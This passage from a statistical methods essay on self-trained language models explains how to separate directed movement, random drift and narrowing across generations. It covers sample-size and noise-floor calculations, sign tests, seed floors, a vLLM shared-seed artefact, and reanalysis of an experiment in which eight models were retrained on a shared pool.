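Independent chains do not share their random steps, so a common direction points to a common cause. Suppose two chains from the same base model have a push of length $b$ and random steps of length $s$. After $t$ generations, the typical cosine between their total displacements is

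$$\frac{b^2t}{b^2t+s^2}.$$

The cosine between chains grows with the generation $t$, while the cosine between successive increments within a chain stays at $b^2/(b^2+s^2)$. If the push is a third as long as the random step, the cosine within a chain is only 0.10, but the cosine between chains reaches 0.53 by generation 10.

This only works if the chains are independent. If they all train their first generation on the same set of base-model outputs, they share one step, which alone gives a cosine of about 0.1 at generation 10. Even when the chains agree, the cause could be the filter, the training procedure or the decoding settings.

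*Anchored or Drifting* (Łapacz and Pawlak, 2026) gives an example of a shared direction without retraining. As images were repeatedly fed back into small image generators with frozen weights, their distance from the original image rose and then flattened. For all six training set sizes, over 90% of the paths that started from an image outside the training data ended closer to the training images than they began. These paths shared a tendency but headed for different images, so their displacement vectors need not have been parallel.

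In another experiment, a small push became visible only after many updates. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied how a student model can acquire a teacher model's preference, such as for owls, by training on number sequences the teacher wrote. They scored each sequence by how much more likely the teacher was to write it when instructed to show the preference. After one update on a sequence, the correlation between its score and the student's movement toward the preference was between 0.05 and 0.27. After 200 updates, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.85 across ten students trained on groups of sequences with different average scores. Part of this increase comes from averaging over groups, which removes the variation between individual sequences. The experiment covered only one round of training, so it shows how a push can build up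 within a generation but not across generations.

### Tests from the study of fossils

Palaeontologists have long had to decide whether a lineage evolved in one direction or wandered. *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation* (Mix, 2022) defines a "minimal trend" as a change too large for sampling error to explain, and a "directed trend" as one too large for sampling error and a random walk together. If a self-trained model's outputs change by more than two samples from the same model differ, that shows only a minimal trend. Mix also warns that the size of a directed trend measures the strength of the evidence for a directional cause, not the strength of the cause.

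*Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* (Hunt, 2006) describes a fossil series by the mean of its steps, which determines the direction, and their variance, which determines how erratic the path is. Over $T$ time steps, the expected change is $T\mu_{\text{step}}$, and its variance is $T\sigma^2_{\text{step}}$ plus the sampling error at both ends. We can use these to calculate how probable the observed changes are under a directional model, in which the mean step is free, and under an unbiased random walk, in which it is zero. A third model, stasis, has independent fluctuations around a fixed value. The three models correspond to the three cases derived above for self-trained models.

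A model with more parameters fits at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so Hunt compares the models by a score that penalises each extra parameter, and treats none of them as the default. In Hunt's survey, *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis* (2007), the directional model had the best support in only 5% of more than 250 fossil series. Hunt's lecture slides, *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, give 49% for the random walk and 46% for stasis. Even the 5% may be too high, since *Evolutionary Mode in Fossil Sequences* attributes part of it to investigator bias. Results for self-trained models could be biased in the same way if researchers mainly report the chains that seem to move in one direction.

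Sampling error accounted for 44% of the variance in these series on average, which makes the steps hard to estimate. Ergon simulated series of ten samples with a known push and realistic errors. The average estimate of the push was correct, but the estimated step variance was negative in 397 of 1,000 runs. A variance can't be negative, so a negative estimate is usually set to zero. This removes the random walk from the model and can make a chance displacement look like strong evidence of a push. Running several independent chains avoids the problem, because the variation between them directly measures how far chance moves a model.

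A directional model can also miss a real cause. Hunt describes a fossil record of about 5,000 stickleback fish that had lost much of their armour. Numerous tests for directionality found no sign of selection, but a model in which the population moved toward an optimum and then stayed near it fitted much better than a random walk. For a self-trained model whose displacement levels off, movement toward an optimum is a better alternative to test than a constant push.

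### The frequency-increment test

Geneticists have the same problem with the frequency of a gene variant in a population, which can change through selection or by chance. In *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013) proposed the frequency-increment test. If the frequency goes from $f$ to $f'$ over a time $\tau$, the rescaled increment is

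$$Y=\frac{f'-f}{\sqrt{2\tau f(1-f)}}.$$

The rescaling is necessary because random changes in a frequency are smaller when it is near 0 or 1. Under chance alone, the values of $Y$ are approximately normal, with a mean of zero and equal variance. A standard t-test then compares their mean with their variation. The test requires at least three time points because two give only one increment, which isn't enough to estimate the variation.

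The test applies to the share of a model's outputs in some category, because under resampling those shares change by the same rule as gene frequencies. Suppose the share of story openings that are about the weather is 40%, 44%, 47%, 52%, 55% and 60% over six generations. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme under chance alone, is below 0.001. If the shares are instead 40%, 46%, 44%, 51%, 55% and 60%, the total change is the same, but the single decline raises the p-value to 0.065.

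In simulations by Feder and colleagues, samples of 100 or fewer individuals per time point made the test conservative, with a false alarm rate below the nominal one but also fewer detections. When they applied the test to viruses evolving at high temperature, with samples of ten or fewer, only one mutation gave a significant result, although most were probably beneficial. The test also loses power when selection is very strong, because the variant takes over so quickly that later measurements add no information. A model that switches completely to one kind of output in its first generation would cause the same problem.

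Feder and colleagues also give a biological example of evidence from independent chains. In yeast, the test found selection for mutations in two of three genes. Mutations in all three had arisen and spread in several parallel populations, so those in the third gene were probably beneficial too. In another experiment, which had only two time points, they pooled the increments from replicate measurements so that they could run the test. A researcher with several short chains could pool increments in the same way.

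Newberry and colleagues applied the test to language in 2017, using 36 English verbs with competing past tenses such as "sneaked" and "snuck". It indicated selection for six of them, and they concluded that chance plays a larger part in language change than linguists had assumed. In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) repeated the analysis, dividing the 200 years of text into periods in different ways. Most divisions still indicated selection for between three and seven verbs, but not always the same ones. The result for "sneak" was significant in almost all the divisions into periods with equal amounts of data, but in none of the divisions into periods of equal length.

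Part of this criticism applies less to self-training, where a generation is a natural unit of time. But a researcher still chooses which generations to measure and where to stop. Karjus and colleagues got a p-value of 0.02 for the whole of one constructed series, but neither end gave a significant result on its own. They also point out that if selection first favours one form and then its rival, the increments cancel and the test result looks like chance. A filter whose preference changes halfway through a chain would produce the same error.

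### Consistent change without movement, and large change without consistency

A measured quantity can keep changing in the same direction while the outputs only narrow around a fixed centre. Suppose decoding removes 10% of a Gaussian's variance in every generation and leaves its mean unchanged. The entropy falls by 0.053 nats each time, so its sign agreement and straightness are both 1. The meaning of a consistent direction therefore depends on which quantity is measured.

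Contraction can move a centroid in a consistent direction if the same kind of output gains share in every generation. The checks described earlier, such as precision and reweighting the old outputs, are therefore needed here too.

Conversely, *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found large changes between published models but little consistency in their direction. It tested three successive releases from each of four families of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five sets of questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety, giving 40 changes between adjacent releases. The changes averaged 8.0 percentage points in size, compared with the 2.2 points expected in a simulation where the underlying scores never changed, and 47.5% of them were declines.

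The audit shows that large changes can occur without a common direction. But it did not study self-training, and the releases differed in training data, instruction tuning and sometimes size, so the results don't show how a model changes when it trains on its own text.

The share of declines alone doesn't show whether each score kept moving in the same direction. If two scores rose at every release and two others fell at every release, half the changes would be declines even though every score kept its direction. Checking for consistency requires comparing successive changes in the same score. In the table of scores that Fan and colleagues published, the two changes had the same sign in 9 of 20 cases. Four of those nine came from Yi, which had only five cases. This result is compatible with changes in random directions, but it doesn't rule out a weak trend, because there are so few pairs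 and all five scores in a family come from the same three models.

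## How many outputs, generations and runs are needed

A researcher can miss a real push by measuring too few outputs, stopping too early or running too few chains. Mistaking chance for a push is also common. Both errors depend on sample size, but a self-training study has four sample sizes, and increasing one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

### Four sample sizes

The table gives the four sizes in the experiment in which Liu and Han retrained eight models on a shared pool.

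| Sample size | Value | Effect of increasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Texts used to train each generation | 2,100 | Chance moves the model less |
| Outputs measured per generation | 800 per model | Measurement error shrinks |
| Generations | 5 | A steady push has longer to build up |
| Independent chains | 2 for most conditions | Chance is easier to separate from a shared cause |

Measuring more outputs locates the model more precisely, but how far the model moves by chance in each generation depends on the number of training texts. If the training texts were fair draws from a Gaussian, 2,100 of them would shift the mean by about 0.022 standard deviations per generation. An average over 800 outputs has an error of about 0.035, so this shift would be smaller than the error in measuring it.

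Researchers often measure the same texts they use for training, which can hide narrowing. Liu and Han measured the first 800 texts that passed a filter that discarded repetitive ones, so their measurements could underestimate how repetitive the model had become. Drawing a separate, unfiltered sample for measurement avoids this.

### The noise floor of a centroid distance

Suppose a researcher draws $n_0$ independent outputs from generation 0 and $n_t$ from generation $t$. Each measured centroid $\bar z$ misses the true one by a random vector whose expected squared length is the total variance divided by the sample size. The two errors are independent, so

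$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\bar z_t-\bar z_0\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_t-\mu_0\rVert^2+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0}{n_0}+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t}{n_t}.$$

The last two terms are the noise floor of the squared distance. If the model has not changed and both samples contain $n$ outputs, the typical distance is $\sqrt{2/n}$ starting standard deviations. That is 0.14 for 100 outputs, 0.05 for 800 and 0.014 for 10,000.

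The noise floor also falls when the outputs narrow. With 100 outputs and a fixed centroid, halving the later model's variance lowers the typical distance from 0.14 to 0.12. A researcher could mistake this drop for movement back toward the base model.

Subtracting an estimate of the floor removes the bias:

$$\lVert\bar z_t-\bar z_0\rVert^2-\frac{s_0^2}{n_0}-\frac{s_t^2}{n_t},$$

where $s^2$ is the sample's total variance, calculated with $n-1$ in the denominator. The result can be negative when the true displacement is small. Negative values should stay in any average over chains, because replacing them with zero would push the average up again.

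### Detecting movement and narrowing

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a change of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of outputs needed per generation is approximately

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{V}{\Delta^2}=7.85\,\frac{V}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change and $V/n$ is the variance of its estimate.

For a one-dimensional Gaussian with a starting variance of 1, the difference between two sample means has variance $2/n$, so detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,570 outputs per generation. A sample variance has a variance of about $2\sigma^4/n$. If the true variance falls from 1 to 0.9, then $V=2(1+0.81)=3.62$, and detecting the fall requires about 2,840 outputs per generation.

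The difference is much larger when chance causes both changes. As derived earlier for maximum likelihood, chance moves the mean by an average of 0.32 standard deviations by the time it has removed 10% of the variance. Detecting a shift of that size takes only 157 outputs, but a test for the loss of variance would have about 10% power with the same number. A researcher with a small sample would therefore usually detect the movement but miss the narrowing.

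The number of outputs needed to detect a change in variance also depends on the shape of the distribution, because outliers make a sample variance less reliable. If the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 6 instead of the Gaussian's 3, detecting the same 10% fall takes about 7,100 outputs.

Embeddings have many dimensions, which can make either change easier or harder to detect. A useful count of dimensions is

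$$D=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)},$$

which equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance, and is smaller if a few dominate. It is the order-2 counterpart of the effective rank. The table gives the outputs needed per generation for Gaussian embeddings with one direction and with 20 equal ones.

| Change | $D=1$ | $D=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 0.1 standard deviations along a known line | 1,570 | 1,570 |
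| The same shift in an unknown direction | 1,570 | 4,190 |
| Shift of 0.1 total standard deviations, unknown direction | 1,570 | 210 |
| All variances fall by 10% | 2,840 | 140 |
| One direction's variance falls by 10%, total variance measured | 2,840 | 62,500 |

Narrowing that is equal in all directions becomes easy to detect because every direction provides evidence of it. Narrowing in only one direction barely changes the total spread. Choosing in advance which line to measure movement along reduces the number of outputs needed by more than half. When $D$ is 20, a shift of "0.1 standard deviations" is much larger if the standard deviation describes the total spread rather than the spread in one direction.

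### Several outputs per prompt

These calculations assume independent outputs, but outputs for the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Let $\rho$ be the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. With $C$ prompts and $k$ outputs for each, the effective sample size for estimating the overall centroid is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Ck}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, the 2,000 outputs from sampling 200 prompts ten times each are equivalent to about 540 independent outputs. Sampling more outputs per prompt can raise this to at most $C/\rho$, or about 667.

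Using the same prompts in every generation removes much of the noise from differences between prompts, because a prompt that attracts unusual answers does so in each generation. The remaining noise comes from variation within prompts and any differences in how much the answers to each prompt changed. The noise floor should then use the within-prompt variance, since subtracting the total variance would remove too much. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han used a new set of prompts for each generation, so differences between prompts add noise to their comparisons across generations.

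Some diversity scores do not detect the dependence between outputs from the same prompt. One of their chains used each prompt ten times, so the 800 measured texts came from 81 prompts. Between 5% and 8% of the texts shared their first three words with another text, compared with at most 0.3% in a chain without repeated prompts. Yet distinct-4 was about 0.999 in both chains. To estimate uncertainty correctly, a researcher should resample whole prompts, keeping all the outputs for each one together.

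### Diversity scores in small samples

Sampling error is as likely to raise a sample mean as to lower it, but it lowers most diversity scores on average. For Shannon entropy, this follows from an exact identity. If $\hat p$ is the distribution of items in a sample from $p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[H(\hat p)]=H(p)-\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p\,\|\,p).$$

The divergence cannot be negative, so the sample entropy is too low on average. For $r$ possible items and a large sample, the shortfall is about $(r-1)/2n$ nats, a classical result that Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, review. The Miller–Madow correction adds the shortfall back, with the observed number of types $\hat r$ in place of $r$:

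$$H_{\text{MM}}=H(\hat p)+\frac{\hat r-1}{2n}.$$

In the 100-word example used earlier, the model's output fell from 25 types to 9, and its Shannon entropy fell by 0.22 bits. The correction adds 0.17 bits to the earlier text and 0.06 to the later one, so the corrected fall is 0.33 bits. The biases differed even though the samples were the same size, because the earlier text had more types. The correction is unreliable when a large share of the vocabulary is too rare to appear in the sample.

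Collision probability has a better correction. If word $v$ occurs $f_v$ times among $N$ words, then

$$\frac{\sum_v f_v(f_v-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

is an unbiased estimate, because it counts only pairs of different positions. Taking its logarithm brings back a small bias. For GPT-2's word frequencies in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, that bias was only about 0.001 bits at 13,000 words.

No similar correction exists for the number of types, because a sample doesn't directly show how many types it missed. The sample can be used to estimate their total probability, but the same total could be split among 100 missing types or 10,000. If $f_1$ is the number of types that appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of all unseen types is $f_1/n$, because each of those types would have been unseen if its one occurrence had been left out of the sample. In the 100-word example, 20 words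 occurred once before self-training and none did afterwards, so the estimated unseen share fell from 20% to zero.

If a rare kind of output has probability $p$, a researcher needs about $3/p$ outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is about 300 outputs if the probability is 1% and 3,000 if it is 0.1%. In a smaller sample, its absence is weak evidence that the model has stopped producing it.

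Support coverage also depends on sample size. Suppose $N$ base outputs have balls that reach their $k$-th neighbours, and the researcher draws $M$ later outputs from an unchanged model. A ball is empty only if the $k$ outputs nearest to its centre, from both samples combined, are all base outputs. The expected coverage is therefore about

$$1-\left(\frac{N}{N+M}\right)^k.$$

With $k=5$, the expected coverage for an unchanged model is 0.97 when the two samples are the same size and 0.87 when the later sample is half as large. The smaller sample would therefore make it look as if the model had lost coverage.

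The Vendi score has the same downward bias. Farnia and colleagues prove that the expected logarithm of the score never falls as the sample grows. In their tests on three image collections, the score was still rising at 20,000 images, roughly the largest number for which they could compute it exactly. At order 2, the bias arises because the average squared similarity includes each output's similarity to itself, which is always 1. If the true score is 100, a sample of 100 outputs gives about 50 and a sample of 1,000 gives about 91. Leaving out the self-comparisons removes most of this bias.

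Farnia and colleagues compared real and generated images at equal sample sizes, averaging over five random subsets at each size. The generated images were less diverse at every size. When they trained the image generator StyleGAN-XL on smaller sets, its images became less diverse. They suggest that finite training sets are one source of the gap, because a finite sample is less diverse than the distribution it was drawn from. The comparison does not measure how much of the gap comes from this source.

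For self-trained models, repeated subsamples of equal size are also the safest way to compare diversity scores. The subsample size still needs reporting, because the change in GPT-2's vocabulary had opposite signs in short and long texts. Some random error also remains, as Srivastava found at 13,000 words, where the min-entropy of untrained copies of the model changed by up to 0.24 bits and the other three main entropies stayed within 0.15 bits.

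### Six increments or six chains

The sign test is the simplest test for a consistent direction. If each increment is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the increments are independent, the probability that all $k$ have the same sign is $2\times(1/2)^k$. This is 0.0625 for five increments and 0.031 for six. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore needs at least six increments, which requires measurements at seven generations, from 0 to 6. With ten increments, at least nine must have the same sign.

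The same arithmetic applies to independent chains. If six chains all end on the same side of the base model, along a line chosen in advance, the p-value is 0.031. Chains are usually the better choice because the push accumulates before the researcher checks its sign. The table gives the power of both tests, ignoring measurement error.

| Size of the push | Ten increments in one chain | Six chains after ten generations |
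|---|---|---|
| A third of the random step | 7% | 39% |
| Equal to the random step | 51% | over 99% |

The assumptions are also more likely to hold for separate chains than for successive increments within one chain. Measurement error and the chain's history create correlations between successive increments. Separate chains avoid these correlations if each has its own seeds, training samples and base measurement.

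Many studies run five chains, one too few to pass an exact two-sided sign test. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026), which reanalyses the results of Shumailov and colleagues, describes their data as five random-seed runs across ten generations. Guo and colleagues also used five seeds. Srivastava notes this limit and so reports the size of each effect and the number of seeds that changed in the same direction. Five chains can still give strong evidence through a t-test, which uses the sizes of the changes as well as their signs. In Srivastava's main experiment, the average changes in collision entropy were between 10.5 and 442 standard errors from zero. But a t-test with so few chains depends on the changes being roughly normally distributed, which five values cannot confirm.

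Measuring many features of one chain cannot replace more chains. If $m$ features have an average pairwise correlation of $r$, they carry as much information about their common movement as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent features. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 features are worth about two. One unusual training sample can shift sentence length, vocabulary and topic together, and another chain may shift them all the other way. Similarly, the eight models that trained on a shared pool are not eight independent chains, because the same random features of the pool affected all of them.

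### The seed floor

The seed floor is the distance between two chains that differ only in their random seeds. Unlike the noise floor, it includes all the effects of randomness during training. A difference between two training methods needs to exceed the seed floor, because each method's chain would have produced different outputs with another seed.

Liu and Han measured the seed floor by running their equal-share condition twice. The average cosine distance between the two runs rose from 0.23 thousandths after one generation to 0.79 thousandths after five. A noise floor would stay about the same unless the spread changed, so the increase suggests that the chains were separating. A researcher should therefore compare each generation with its own seed floor.

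They used this floor to judge what happened when one model, Phi-2, wrote more of the shared pool. When Phi-2 wrote half of the pool, the models ended 5.0 and 6.9 seed floors from the equal-share condition in the two runs. When it wrote 28%, they ended only 1.4 and 2.9 seed floors away. These ratios also depend on the encoder, and with a different one, the figures for the half share fell to 2.2 and 2.6.

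The seed floor can also help distinguish directed from undirected displacement. If two chains have moved the same distance from the base model and the cosine between their displacements is $c$, the squared distance between them is $2(1-c)$ times the squared displacement of either. This ratio is 2 for chains that moved independently in many dimensions and close to 0 for chains that moved in the same direction. In Liu and Han's experiment, it was about 0.01 after five generations, when the models had moved 0.083 from their starting points.

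Two chains give only one estimate of the seed floor. Six chains give 15 pairwise distances, but these are not independent because each chain appears in five of them.

Runs with the same seed can still give different results. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han found that distinct-4 varied by up to 0.017 between such runs after three generations. The same chain differed by up to 0.07 between two computing clusters. A researcher who ran one condition on each cluster could mistake a difference between the clusters for an effect of the training method.

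Using the same prompts and random seeds for two conditions in each generation can reduce noise, because some of the random variation cancels in their difference. Reusing seeds from one generation to the next is much riskier.

### When replayed randomness looks like collapse

*Break Step* traces a rapid loss of diversity to how vLLM, a program that runs language models on many requests at once, handles random seeds. For each possible token $v$, which the model assigns probability $p_v$, vLLM draws a random number $q_v$ from an exponential distribution. It then picks the token with the largest $p_v/q_v$, so it selects each token with probability exactly $p_v$. But if a researcher sets one seed for a whole batch, every request gets the same random numbers at the same step.

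Suppose a token has probability $p$ and its random number is $x$. The probability that it wins against the other tokens is

$$w_x(p)=e^{-x(1-p)/p}.$$

If $p=0.1$ and $x=0.05$, the result is 0.64, so a token that should appear in 10% of the requests appears in 64% of them because they all share $x$. Now suppose that training raises the token's probability halfway from 0.1 to 0.64, to 0.37. If the next generation uses the same seed, $x$ is 0.05 again and the token appears in 92% of the requests. With a new random number, it would appear in 37% on average.

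The shared seed makes the training sample effectively much smaller. In Liu and Han's simplified model, when 2,100 texts share one draw, the variance of a rare token's frequency is about a thousand times what it would be if the texts were independent, or about what two independent texts would give.

Liu and Han tested the four possible seed rules on two models, retraining each from its base weights in every generation. The table shows distinct-4 after three generations; all starting values were at least 0.98.

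| Shared by all requests | Reused every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Rapid collapse required both sharing and reuse. In the seven models where it occurred, from five families, distinct-4 fell to between 0.045 and 0.38, but it stayed at or above 0.98 in all seven with independent seeds. Most of these results come from one chain per condition, but the difference is far larger than the variation between reruns, and it recurred in all three models that Liu and Han tested with a second chain seed.

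Replaying the seed also made the outputs appear to move. In StableLM-2-1.6B, the cosine distance from generation 0 reached 0.18 with the replayed seed and 0.0025 with independent seeds. Running more chains wouldn't have exposed the error, because a chain with a different replayed seed also collapsed. If every chain had used the same seed, the random numbers would have made the same words more likely at the same steps, and the chains could have seemed to move in the same direction.

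A new shared seed in each generation slows the process but doesn't fully prevent it. In two of three longer chains, one phrase still grew to 15% and 30% of the texts by generation 8. Using a different seed for every request in every generation fixes this. The problem can also be detected before any training. In five base models, 6% to 9% of the texts produced with a shared seed had the same first three words as another text, compared with at most 0.3% with separate seeds.

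The artefact may affect published results. Liu and Han found a shared seed in the code of a peer-reviewed study that retrained Gemma-2-27B. In one iteration of the study's released data, three quarters of the rows were texts that each occurred 54 to 60 times. They do not claim to know how much this influenced the study's findings. A replayed seed does not always cause the collapse, which did not appear within six generations at a temperature of 0.7.

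### An example design

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small model narrows, moves in a consistent direction, or does both over ten generations. Each generation trains on 10,000 unfiltered texts, starting from the base weights. For measurement, the researcher draws one separate output for each of 2,000 fixed prompts. Every request has its own seed, which changes each generation.

The researcher fixes two main tests in advance. The first checks whether the chains end on the same side of the base model along a chosen line, and the second checks whether their total variance changes in the same direction. Six chains that all agree give a p-value of 0.031, which doubles to 0.0625 after allowing for two tests, so six are not enough. Seven that all agree give 0.016, which doubles to 0.031. The researcher runs seven chains, plus a pilot chain that can be used to choose the line, and trains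 seven more copies of the model on human text for the same number of updates.

Three of the four sample sizes determine the error in one chain's displacement along the line. If training is fair resampling, the error has a variance of

$$\frac{t}{n_{\text{train}}}+\frac{2}{n_{\text{measured}}}=\frac{10}{10{,}000}+\frac{2}{2{,}000}=0.002,$$

or a standard deviation of 0.045. The first term comes from chance during training, and measuring more outputs cannot reduce it. The number of chains then determines how reliably a push stands out from this error. The table gives the smallest changes by generation 10 that would make all seven chains agree in 80% of such studies. It assumes Gaussian embeddings, with 20 equal directions where the number matters.

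| Change by generation 10 | Smallest detectable size |
|---|---|
| Movement along a line known in advance | 0.08 standard deviations |
| Movement along a line estimated from the pilot chain | 0.14 standard deviations |
| Movement beyond that of the copies trained on human text, known line | 0.12 standard deviations |
| Equal loss of variance in every direction | about 3% |
| Loss of variance along one chosen line | about 11% |

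The pilot chain raises the threshold because its displacement includes random movement, so the line through it is only partly aligned with the push. A line based on what the filter or training method should favour is better where possible.

These thresholds are optimistic because real training has sources of variation that fair resampling leaves out. The seed floor would show how large that variation is. If the chains vary twice as much as assumed, the smallest detectable movement along a known line doubles to 0.17 standard deviations.

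This study would usually miss a push of 0.003 standard deviations per generation, since all seven chains would move the same way in only about 13% of studies. It could show that a chain had lost a kind of output that made up 1% of the base model's texts, but not one that made up 0.1%, because a kind that rare has a 14% chance of being absent from 2,000 outputs even if the model is unchanged. If each chain moved a long way in a different direction, the sign test would show no shared direction, but the corrected centroid distances would show the movement. The study would also miss any change the encoder does not capture and any push that appears only after generation 10. Because all the chains start from one base model, their agreement would not show that another model would move the same way.

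## What experiments that measured both changes found

The table gives the expected sign of each measure's change from generation 0 in five cases, after allowing for the noise floor. It assumes that narrowing and widening happen evenly around a fixed centre, and that movement does not change the distribution's shape.

| Measure | Narrowing | Directed movement | Undirected movement | Narrowing and directed movement | Widening |
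|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text entropy | − | 0 | 0 | − | + |
| Total variance of embeddings | − | 0 | 0 | − | + |
| Precision | 0 | − | − | − | − |
| Recall | − | − | − | − | 0 |
| Centroid displacement | 0 | + | + | + | 0 |
| KL divergence, later to base | + | + | + | + | + |
| Cross-entropy under the base model | − | + | + | − or + | + |
| Cosine between the displacements of independent chains | 0 | + | 0 | + | 0 |

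KL divergence rises in every case. Only the last row distinguishes directed from undirected movement, and it requires at least two chains.

Four studies from 2026 followed self-trained models over several generations and reported evidence on both kinds of change. None of them covers every row, and the one that measured movement most carefully did not report how spread out any single model's outputs were.

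### Eight models retrained on a shared pool

The most detailed record of movement comes from Liu and Han's experiment with eight models that trained on a shared pool of their own text. The models came from six organisations and had one to three billion parameters. They generated text by continuing short prompts cut from human text, and each model restarted from its base weights in every generation. Liu and Han embedded the texts with the DeBERTa-v3 encoder. In the main condition, every model wrote an equal share of the pool. Liu and Han ran two chains in this condition and extended one of them from generation 5 to generation 10.

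After five generations the models' centroids had moved by an average cosine distance of 0.083, or about 24 degrees. The seed floor, which is how far apart the two chains ended up, was 0.00079, or about 2 degrees. The models' movement was therefore about ten times the seed floor in degrees. It was about 100 times the seed floor in cosine distance, which grows roughly with the square of the angle.

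The 20 most common function words, such as "the" and "of", also fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words, and average word length rose from 6.2 to 7.3 characters. Perplexity under an outside model, GPT-2 Large, rose from 93 to 495. Many later texts ended in chains of loosely related words.

The models' outputs did not become repetitive. Liu and Han report a lowest distinct-4 of 0.94 for any model in the first five generations, although a few values in their appendix are closer to 0.93. The type-token ratio in the first 100 words of a text rose from 0.89 to 0.965.

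A large displacement and a rising perplexity suggest that the outputs moved, and the word scores show no sign of narrowing. But the outputs could also have widened as they moved, or narrowed in subject matter in a way that word scores don't detect. The total variance of each model's outputs would help distinguish these possibilities. For unit-length embeddings, that variance depends only on the length of the centroid, which Liu and Han discarded when they scaled every centroid to unit length.

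### Evidence that the models kept one direction

The table shows how closely the direction of the displacement at each generation matched that at generation 5. The last column gives the cosine for a random walk that covered the same distances. As shown earlier, this cosine is the square root of the ratio between the two squared displacements.

| Generation | Displacement (thousandths) | Cosine with generation 5 | Random walk |
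|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3 | 0.755 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 35.6 | 0.907 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 54.9 | 0.974 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 71.8 | 0.996 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 97.8 | 0.986 | 0.92 |

The cosine of 0.986 between the displacements at generations 5 and 10 is weaker evidence of a fixed direction than it looks, because a random walk whose steps shrank in the same way would give about 0.92. If we treat the eight models' averages as a single model, the centroid moved 0.41 by generation 5, and after that only about 0.03 forward and 0.07 sideways, in straight-line distance between unit vectors. The later displacement points almost the same way as the earlier one mainly because it includes it. The first few generations are better evidence, since their observed cosines are much further above those of a random walk.

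Between generations 1 and 4 the cosine distance grew by a factor of 4.7, so the straight-line distance grew by a factor of about 2.2. A random walk would have doubled the straight-line distance and a constant push would have quadrupled it, so this growth alone would have wrongly suggested a random walk. The actual cause appears to be the weakening push mentioned earlier.

The strongest evidence is that the two chains' displacements had an average cosine of 0.993 with each other. The displacements of two independent random walks in a space with many dimensions would have a cosine near 0. Within one chain, each model's displacement had a cosine of 0.97 with the average displacement of the other seven, but this is weaker evidence because all eight trained on the same pool.

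The common cause behind this agreement appears to lie in the decoding settings.

### How decoding set the direction

Liu and Han's sampler combined a repetition penalty with a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score further with each use. Function words are the most repeated words in English, so both penalties suppress them. The next model learns from text with fewer function words, and the sampler then suppresses them again.

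To test this explanation, Liu and Han ran a variant without the penalties. Its base models wrote 302 function words per thousand instead of 211, and the rate rose to 339 by generation 4 instead of falling. Average distinct-4 fell from 0.97 to 0.77. By then the repetition filter was rejecting about half of the continuations, so the unfiltered outputs were probably more repetitive than this score suggests.

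Removing the penalties therefore reversed the movement and introduced repetition. The variant without penalties had only one chain per condition, but the rate rose in all four generations. With the penalties, it fell in every generation of all 14 runs. The GPT-2 entropy study described earlier also found that sampling settings determined whether common words gained or lost share.

Under the penalties, the function-word rate fell by 27%, 25%, 17%, 13% and 6% in successive generations and levelled off at about 74 per thousand. This looks more like an approach to a stable value than a steady decline. A researcher who began measuring at generation 6 could have concluded that the models were stable.

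The same penalised sampler produced both the training texts and the measured texts. We therefore know how the models wrote under the penalties, but not how far their unpenalised outputs had moved. A second sample from each generation, drawn without penalties, would have shown this.

### Two encoders disagree about convergence

Liu and Han also measured the spread between models, the average distance between the eight centroids. Measured with DeBERTa-v3, it started at 7.7 thousandths, peaked at 11.2 and ended at 8.4, so the models finished about as far apart as they began. Measured with all-mpnet-base-v2, an encoder trained to recognise similar meanings, the models converged, with the spread falling from 101 to 21.

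The texts were the same, so the disagreement must come from what each encoder responds to. The second encoder may have placed the models far apart at first because they wrote about different things, and closer together once they all produced similar strings of loosely related words. Liu and Han do not test this explanation. Neither result is more correct until someone decides which differences matter.

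Results from the different encoders agree much better on movement than on convergence, so the conclusion that the models moved in a consistent direction depends less on the choice of encoder. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the models' displacements within a chain still had a cosine of 0.89 with one another, and the displacements of the two chains had a cosine of 0.96.

Spread between models also can't stand in for the missing total variance, because models can converge without any one of them narrowing.

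### Delay and departure

A model's centroid can end up in different places under two training conditions because it followed different paths or because it moved more slowly along the same path. Liu and Han measure these two effects separately. For each model, they join the centroids from generations 0 to 5 in the equal-share condition into a path, then find the point on that path nearest to the model's centroid in another condition. The delay is the distance from this point to the equal-share centroid from the same generation. The departure is the distance from this point to the other condition's centroid.

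Suppose an equal-share model moves one unit per generation along a straight path. At generation 5 it is at $(5,0)$, while the same model in another condition is at $(3,1)$. The nearest point on the path is $(3,0)$, so the second model is two generations behind and one unit off the path. The squared separation is $2^2+1^2=5$, and delay accounts for 80% of it. On a curved path, the two parts do not add up exactly to the squared separation, and a third term makes up the difference.

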